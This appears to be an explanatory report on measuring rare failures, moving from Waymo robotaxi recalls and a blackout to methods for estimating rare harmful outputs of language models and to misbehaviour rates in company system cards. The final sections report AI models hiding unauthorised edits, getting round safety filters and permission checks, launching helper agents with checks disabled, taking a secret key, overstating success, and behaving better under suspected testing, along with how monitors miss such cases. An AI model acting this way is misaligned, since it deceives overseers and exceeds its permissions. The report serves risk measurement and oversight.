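This time Waymo changed how the taxis drove before returning them to freeways. It began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and had updated all the driverless vehicles by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them over other freeway hazards, and slows the taxi when it may be in one.

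| Recall | Vehicles | Interim step | Change in driving behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | 950 | Whole driverless fleet off the road | Robotaxi stays put after this kind of collision |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and changed maps | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving | Better recognition of construction zones and lower speed in them |

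### What a narrower ODD can and cannot do

Narrowing an ODD reduces exposure to a situation but does not improve the vehicle's behaviour in it. Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, roughly the figure that *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives for Waymo. Suppose also that a taxi comes to an impassable flooded road on 1 trip in 50,000, and drives into the water 1 time in 5. The fleet then has 10 encounters and 2 failures a week.

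If weather limits prevent 9 of the 10 encounters, the fleet has one failure every five weeks. The company would get the same result by keeping the old limits and improving the software so that a taxi drives into the water only 1 time in 50. But when a flood arrives without warning, the taxis with tighter limits are ten times as likely to drive into it as the ones with better software.

Weather limits also prevent many trips that would have gone well. If they cancel 2% of all trips, the company loses 10,000 trips a week to prevent fewer than two failures. That may be justified for a few weeks, especially if a failure could drown someone, but the lost trips give the company a strong commercial reason to improve the software and lift the limits.

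A restriction works only if someone or something recognises the excluded condition in time. Freeways are easy to exclude because their locations are fixed and mapped. Planned closures are harder because the company needs up-to-date information about roadworks, and cones that workers put out unexpectedly are harder still. Because a flood can appear within minutes, Waymo had to exclude the times and places where it expected flooding. Its taxis were in Atlanta on 20 May because it had not expected flooding there.

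This also explains why Waymo could reliably keep its taxis out of freeway construction zones only by keeping them off freeways altogether, even though most freeway miles have no closed lanes.

Waymo has an advantage over Tesla, whose customers could ignore the limits of Autopilot's design. Waymo owns and runs its fleet, so it could apply the new flood limits to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident. For stopped school buses, it changed the software instead of adding limits.

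### The San Francisco power cut

A widespread emergency can put hundreds of taxis in the same unusual situation at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out, and some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them, where other drivers had to swerve round them.

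Waymo had prepared its taxis for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the taxis treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and some taxis blocked traffic while they waited.

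A simplified example shows how this can happen even if every taxi follows a sensible rule. Suppose 500 taxis are driving through a blackout. Each reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in five, so the fleet sends 20 requests a minute. If the remote assistants can answer only 10 a minute, a queue builds. It stops growing when 250 taxis are waiting, because the 250 still moving send only 10 requests a minute. From then on, each taxi that asks for help waits about 25 minutes for an answer.

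With the same number of assistants, a fleet of 200 taxis would send 8 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. This fits Waymo's account that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The rule became less suitable as the fleet grew, although each taxi still followed it as before.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. This can make the delays worse, because someone may have to move one taxi before another can leave. That is difficult if remote assistants deal with each vehicle separately.

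Failures are independent if one taxi's failure does not make another's more likely. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis is stuck for a thousandth of the time. If they get stuck independently, one taxi is stuck on average, and the chance of finding more than ten stuck at a given moment is about 1 in 100 million. If one shared cause stops all 1,000 together for a thousandth of the time, the average is still one, but the whole fleet blocks the streets for almost nine hours a year. The failure rate per taxi or per mile would be the same in both cases.

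The freeway incidents show the same clustering on a smaller scale, since 12 of the 13 events that Waymo dated in its recall report happened on two days. Failures can also share a cause that doesn't come from the road. The Next Web reports that more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, in April during a service outage.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from testing, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. Waymo has plenty of evidence from the 7,000 dark signals about how a taxi crosses a junction without working lights, but only one test of how its fleet copes with a blackout that affects a third of San Francisco. A second blackout, in heavy rain or during the weekday rush hour, could go differently.

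Waymo began giving its taxis information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The taxis should then send fewer requests to remote assistants, which would shorten the queues but also remove a check on the taxis' decisions. Waymo could keep that check where it matters most by requiring a taxi to wait for a remote assistant after hitting someone. This rule would seldom overload the staff, because collisions with pedestrians are much less likely than dark signals to happen to hundreds of taxis at once.

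Waymo also paused its service during the blackout, but it could not remove its taxis from the streets immediately. It had them pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to congestion. One taxi stopped at the kerb is usually a minor obstruction, but when hundreds have to stop at once, the operator needs enough places to put them and a way to keep the roads clear for emergency vehicles.

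## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A harmful answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be rare for two reasons. Few people may send the query that causes it, or the model may seldom give that answer to a common query. For example, a model can receive the same query thousands of times and answer it harmfully only once.

### Rare queries and rare answers

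A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same query gets the same answer. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and otherwise complies. A test using greedy decoding would normally record a refusal every time, even though one in a thousand users who made the request would get help.

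Query-level risk is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. It is the conditional failure probability in the earlier formula, with the query as the situation. The overall failure rate also depends on how often people send each query, which the operational profile records.

Two models with the same average rate of harmful answers can pose different risks. Suppose each gives one harmful answer per million messages. The first always answers one particular query harmfully, and that query makes up a millionth of its messages. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any query harmfully. Anyone who learns the first model's weak query can get a harmful answer at will, while a user of the second would need a million attempts on average. The first model's developer could also block that query, but the second model's risk isn't tied to any particular query.

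### One in a million at deployment scale

People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out. Suppose a model answers a million queries a day and each has a risk of one in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

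If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a query harmfully and receives a million queries a day, it would give no harmful answers on about 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues put the daily chance of at least one harmful answer at about 1, because they multiply the number of queries by the risk per query. That product is the expected number of harmful answers, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is far below 1. At a billion queries a day, the same model would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

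The 63% figure applies only if failures are independent. If someone posts a prompt that reliably produces a harmful answer, thousands of people may copy it on the same day, much as one power cut stopped many Waymo taxis at once.

By the rule of three, a developer would need 3 million answers, none of them harmful, to claim with 95% confidence that the risk of a harmful answer is at most one in a million. A person or another model would have to check each answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small risks from far fewer samples.

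### Rare inputs in very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study from the Alignment Research Center, used models with one, two or four layers, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. The inputs were random strings of tokens, for example from Python code or Spanish text, and the "failure" was that the model chose one particular token next. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the input alone determined whether the failure occurred.

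"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tokens that the model output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as measured by running it on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens by chance. One group of methods, called importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unusual those inputs were. The other group extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, without needing to find an input that produced the token. Both groups did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

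*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, a search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. It proposes dividing the rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure.

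In their tests on similarly small models, the best method depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of error. Their own method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the older method, but it would also raise more false alarms.

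Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Their experiments did not cover long answers or sequences of actions, which are usually the outputs that worry people.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied commercial models and behaviour closer to real misuse. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. When that behaviour is a harmful answer, this probability is the query-level risk. Even if no evaluation query has produced a harmful answer, some are more likely to than others, and the method uses these differences to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger deployment.

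They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the probability. It is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. The conversion makes use of extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the highest scores:

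$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, and *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and then convert that score back into a probability.

In an invented evaluation of 1,000 queries, suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Extending it gives these forecasts:

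| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The evaluators might never see a harmful answer if they sampled each of the 1,000 queries once. But according to the forecast, a deployment of a million queries will probably include a query with about a one-in-four chance of getting a harmful answer.

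### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and the versions of them that existed before safety training. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

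The table converts their average errors into factors. A factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | About 20 | About 320 |

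The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If the average miss was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that missing by even a large factor made little practical difference, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so the line was also the safer choice.

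In these experiments, Jones and colleagues mostly avoided having to judge which answers were harmful. They wrote one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, or a key word in it. This takes little compute, because the model's own token probabilities give the result in one run, but it doesn't count other ways of saying the same thing.

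They therefore ran a smaller test in which a model wrote at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and counted the answers that contained the key word. The forecasts for the worst query were now off by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with about 3 for taking the highest value in the evaluation. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this three times out of four. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only 10,000 queries, and a key word can also appear in a harmless answer.

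In another experiment, which did not involve attacks, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability that a model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. Across random groups of ten questions, however, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show how a model would behave in an open-ended task.

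### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues studied the other kind of rarity. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They added no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. Each model gave one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

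| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests that received harmful answers rose from 1 to about 56, so a developer who had run only the greedy test would have missed nearly all of them. The ranking of models can also change as more answers are sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers each.

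The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. A request counts the same whether 1 or 5,000 of its answers were harmful, so the figure does not measure how often the model answers harmfully. The share would rise with more attempts. A request with a 1 in 100,000 risk of a harmful answer per attempt has only about a 10% chance of producing one in 10,000 attempts, so most such requests still looked safe.

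With so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000. About 63% of the requests would then appear to have at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used a small language model as the judge. It scored answers in steps from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

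The Olmo result limits how large this problem can be, at least for that model. Even if every flagged request were a false alarm, and false alarms were equally likely for all requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about 1 answer in 50,000. But other models may give more vague or half-compliant answers, which are harder to judge. Having people check a sample of flagged answers would show how many of the very small risks are real. Judges also miss harmful answers, and a judge that missed half of them would halve the estimated risk.

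### Importance sampling with an altered model

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, but applied it to answers instead of inputs. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often. They then gave each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

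Here *k* is the number of sampled answers and *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of them. The original model gives that answer with probability *p* and the altered model with probability *q*. The judge's verdict *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 5. Each time it appears, it gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered model, it should appear about 100 times, so the estimate is

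$$\frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001$$

which is the correct risk. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer and estimating a risk of zero. A single harmful answer would have given an estimate of 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high.

Real models can give many different harmful answers, and the altered model may rarely produce some of them. Suppose the original model gives a second harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, which raises the true risk to 2 in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only 1 time in 100,000. There is a 99.5% chance that the second answer won't appear in 500 samples, and the estimate will then be about half the true risk. If it does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 2%, which is 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average but nearly always too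 low. Angell and colleagues therefore search for an altered model that makes harmful answers common while staying close to the original.

They report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000. It also did at least as well on two problems that arise with harmless questions: flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

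Their check, however, used 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm risks far below 1 in 10,000. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true risk between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 1,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's risk at about 5 in a trillion, which may be right, but nobody could confirm it by sampling answers.

The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model they can reach only through a website. And it deliberately produces many harmful outputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, which is a reason to prefer forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. The danger is usually small for text that stays in a laboratory, but it could be serious for a system that can act on other computers.

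*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses another sampling method, which moves step by step towards the rare outputs of interest without altering the model. According to Angell and colleagues, these experiments concerned the readability of text from a model trained on short, simple stories, so they are not yet evidence about harmful answers.

### How rewording changes the risk

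Angell and colleagues then asked another language model, Grok-3, to reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's risk rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

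The highest of 25 uncertain estimates could be high partly by chance, so Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers directly from three models, for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. The corresponding shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Chance in the first estimates can't explain differences this large.

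If users choose among the 25 wordings equally often, and only the worst has a noticeable risk, Phi-4's average risk for that request is 0.19/25, or about 0.8%. That is roughly 8,000 times the risk with the original wording, so an evaluation that used only the original would have classed the request as almost perfectly safe. Changing a few words can make an apparently safe request risky, just as the motorcycle hidden behind a van made an apparently safe situation risky in the taxi example.

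### When evaluation queries differ from real use

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same source. This was true in their tests because they randomly divided one large set of queries. Real users may ask about different things, and people who want harmful answers will change their wording when a model refuses. A company can reduce the difference by testing the model on earlier queries from its own users, but it cannot learn from them what people will try after a new model comes out.

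Even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, a small sample can miss a whole kind of query. Suppose the model handles one kind of query badly, and 1 query in 10,000 is of that kind. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores describe only ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them gives a forecast that is far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that if a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common queries can predict how it will score on the rare ones.

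They found this kind of error on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues had attempted.

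Their analysis may also explain why the earlier forecasts were more often too high than too low. Random variation among the highest scores tends to push the line towards overestimates, while a missing kind of query pushes it towards underestimates. Claude wrote the queries about one substance from one set of instructions, so they were less varied than those of real users and may have been alike enough for the first effect to prevail.

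Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In an artificial game in which a model had to protect a password, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training requires scores from large sets of queries, so it does not help with kinds of queries the developers have never collected. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by giving the harmful part of an answer later.

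Angell and colleagues also made a forecast, with good results, but their test was easier. They randomly chose 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used them to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. Each request had 25 wordings, so on average seven or eight of them would have been in the 30%. The forecast therefore shows that a sample of wordings can be used to predict the highest risk among other wordings of the same requests, but it provides little evidence about new requests. Their estimates could still improve the method of Jones and colleagues, who used fixed sentences because sampling whole answers took too much computation.

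The choice of models also limits these results. Angell and colleagues tested small models that answered a single message without first reasoning at length, and the Claude models in the 2025 experiments are now several generations old. Newer systems may refuse more reliably, but they carry out long, multi-step tasks in which a harmful action may depend on all the steps before it. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to conversations, but this requires a second model to imitate the user, which adds another assumption about real use.

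None of these experiments measured how often people send such queries. If requests like the 313 made up 1 in 10,000 messages and had an average risk of 1 in 1,000, a service with a billion messages a day would give about 100 harmful answers to them daily. If they made up 1 in a million, it would give about one. A company needs records of live use to tell which frequency is closer. To know how many harmful answers reach users, it would also have to count those its filters stopped.

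## Failure rates that AI companies report from live use

A company that runs a chatbot can count from its own records how often people send risky queries and how often the answers are bad. OpenAI published some ChatGPT figures in October 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported rates of misbehaviour that they call rare or very low. OpenAI's best-known figures from 2025 measure exposure to risky queries, not how often ChatGPT fails.

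### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation. One involves emotional reliance, an attachment to ChatGPT that may come at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
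|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The total of 800 million comes from OpenAI's chief executive, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The Decoder, a news site, converted the rates into numbers of people in the same way. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so the three groups together contain between 1.2 million and 3 million people.

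OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", which is fair as a share of messages, although more than a million people a week is a large number. These figures measure how often such conversations occur, not how often ChatGPT handles them badly. The 0.15% would be the same whether ChatGPT responded well or badly to all 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning.

The choice between counting users and counting messages matters as much here as the choice between miles and encounters did for Waymo. One message in a week can put a user in the first column, however many ordinary messages that person sends. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is a seventh of the share of users, so if the average user sends 100 messages a week, affected users send an average of about 14 that show such signs. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit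 signs for users but both explicit and implicit signs for messages.

A weekly share also can't show how many people are affected in a year. If 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

### Why the test scores do not give a live failure rate

OpenAI also tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model until 3 October, and the update that replaced it. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader checked the answers against OpenAI's own standard. The table compares the drop in bad answers on these tests, calculated from the scores, with the drop OpenAI estimates in live use.

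| Test | August version met the standard | October version met the standard | Drop in bad answers, test | Drop in bad answers, live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

OpenAI chose the conversations in its suicide test because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the October version's 9% failure rate on that test by 1.2 million people therefore does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them a week.

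OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks that the company published with the model, says that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers in difficult conversations broke the rules on harassment. In a simulation of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of turns would potentially break its harassment policy, a rate about 320 times lower. Part of the gap exists because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

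The multiplication also applies a rate per answer to a number of people, though a person in distress may receive many answers in a week. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, and each of the 1.2 million people receives 20 answers. If the failures are independent, about 2% of the people, or 24,000, get at least one bad answer. That is only 4.5 times lower than 108,000, even though the failure rate per answer is 90 times lower than on the test.

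To calculate the real number, an outsider would need to know what share of answers fell short in live conversations of this kind, but OpenAI published only the change in that share. A 65% drop could be from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

Even experts would not agree on the exact number of failures. Clinicians judging whether an answer was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

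Tests and live measurements can disagree about whether a model has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5. Early live trials suggested a slight improvement, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that such trials are small and bad answers are very uncommon. For example, a trial of a million messages would include only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. If 1% of the answers to those messages were bad, the trial would include about one bad answer of this kind.

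Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version scored 50.7% on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, OpenAI reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had warned that the test was new and might change, so the difference probably comes from the test.

OpenAI's later reports still don't establish the live failure rate. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI reported seeing no increase in undesirable answers on these three subjects during live trials. That is reassuring, but readers who don't know the earlier rate can't tell how many undesirable answers remain.

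### Long conversations

In August 2025, two months before it published the figures on distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but then give a harmful answer many messages later.

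A low average failure rate could therefore hide a much higher rate in long conversations. These may be a small part of traffic, but people in crisis may be especially likely to have them.

In October, OpenAI estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations it had chosen for difficulty. The failure rate this implies depends on whether the figure counts conversations or individual answers. If 95% of conversations contain no bad answer, 1 in 20 contains at least one. If 95% of answers are good and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 answers has about a 92% chance of containing at least one bad answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI simulated users who keep a conversation going and measured the share of the model's messages that followed its policies.

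### "Rare" misbehaviour in the system cards of 2026

Companies also use "rare" for failures that occur while a model works on a computer, such as when it writes and runs code. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, in "a few rare instances", earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. One version edited files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the change history.

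Anthropic reported that this behaviour occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing and in less than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. The first limit is ten times the second, so a reader needs to know whether a quoted limit refers to interactions or transcripts. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version, but cautioned that the rate might be higher in uses with more opportunities for a cover-up.

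Anthropic also explained why less frequent misbehaviour need not mean less risk. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk as well. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people tend to give it more access and watch it less closely. If failures become a tenth as frequent but each does twenty times the damage, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It had not known the level of risk when it began using those versions, partly because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

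Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes "rare" cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases in which it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic gives the same limit for both, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so "rare" and "very rare" do not mark separate numerical ranges as the aviation terms do. A completion is one output of the model, and a long programming session may need hundreds. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 completions, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include such a case.

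OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To estimate rates before a release, it takes recorded coding tasks from its own staff and has the new model redo the final turn with simulated tools. OpenAI counts failures directly in a large sample of these realistic tasks, rather than using statistics to forecast the worst query.

For GPT-5.5, an automated monitor rated 0.01% of these turns at severity 3 and none at severity 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

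OpenAI calls the prevalence of this behaviour "very low", which is true of severity 3. But the monitor flagged another 13.6% of Astra's tasks, about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2, for things such as overstating success. Whether misbehaviour is rare therefore depends on which severity levels are counted.

| Model | Behaviour | Rate | Denominator | How the company found cases | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
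| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Concealing a forbidden action | Under 0.001%; under 0.0001% | Interactions; Claude Code transcripts | Internal testing; automated monitoring of stored transcripts | Individual cases described |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Working around safety filters or permission checks | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions | Monitoring of internal use | Aims described: finishing the user's task |
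| GPT-5.5 | Potential harassment violations | 0.056% | Conversation turns | Automated labels on simulated user traffic | One category for all violations |
| GPT-5.5 | Severe misbehaviour in coding | 0.01% | Final turns of internal coding tasks | Automated monitor on simulated work | Level 3 of 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Severe misbehaviour in coding | 0.063% | Final turns of internal coding tasks | Automated monitor on simulated work | Level 3 or above |

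Astra's rate is six times GPT-5.5's, but this does not show that Astra behaves worse, because OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11 in the meantime and the tasks were different. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because both models redid the same tasks.

A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed the suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. Astra's advantage over Sol seems fairly robust, but its absolute rate in real work could be higher than 0.063%.

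### How detection errors distort a low rate

All these rates depend on software that looks for bad messages or actions, and such software makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a share *p* of messages is really bad. The detector catches a share *r* of the bad ones, which engineers call its recall, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. It then flags

$$p \times r + (1-p) \times f$$

of all messages. Take a million messages of which 100 are bad, so that *p* is 0.01%, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 90 bad messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. A company that reported all flags would give a rate of 0.109%, eleven times too high. If its staff checked every flag and dropped the false alarms, it would report 0.009%, which is slightly too low.

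OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its report on users in distress, where it compares the task to screening for an uncommon disease. It has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. False alarms about 7 in 10,000 users would produce the entire 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

Missed cases are the greater worry for severe misbehaviour. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 monitor on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, and the monitor rated them at severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI then removed the descriptions of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind that nobody had anticipated. Without them, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as severity 3, though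 it still rated 95% at severity 2 or above. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss more than half of the cases of a new kind of severe misbehaviour. OpenAI says it is developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

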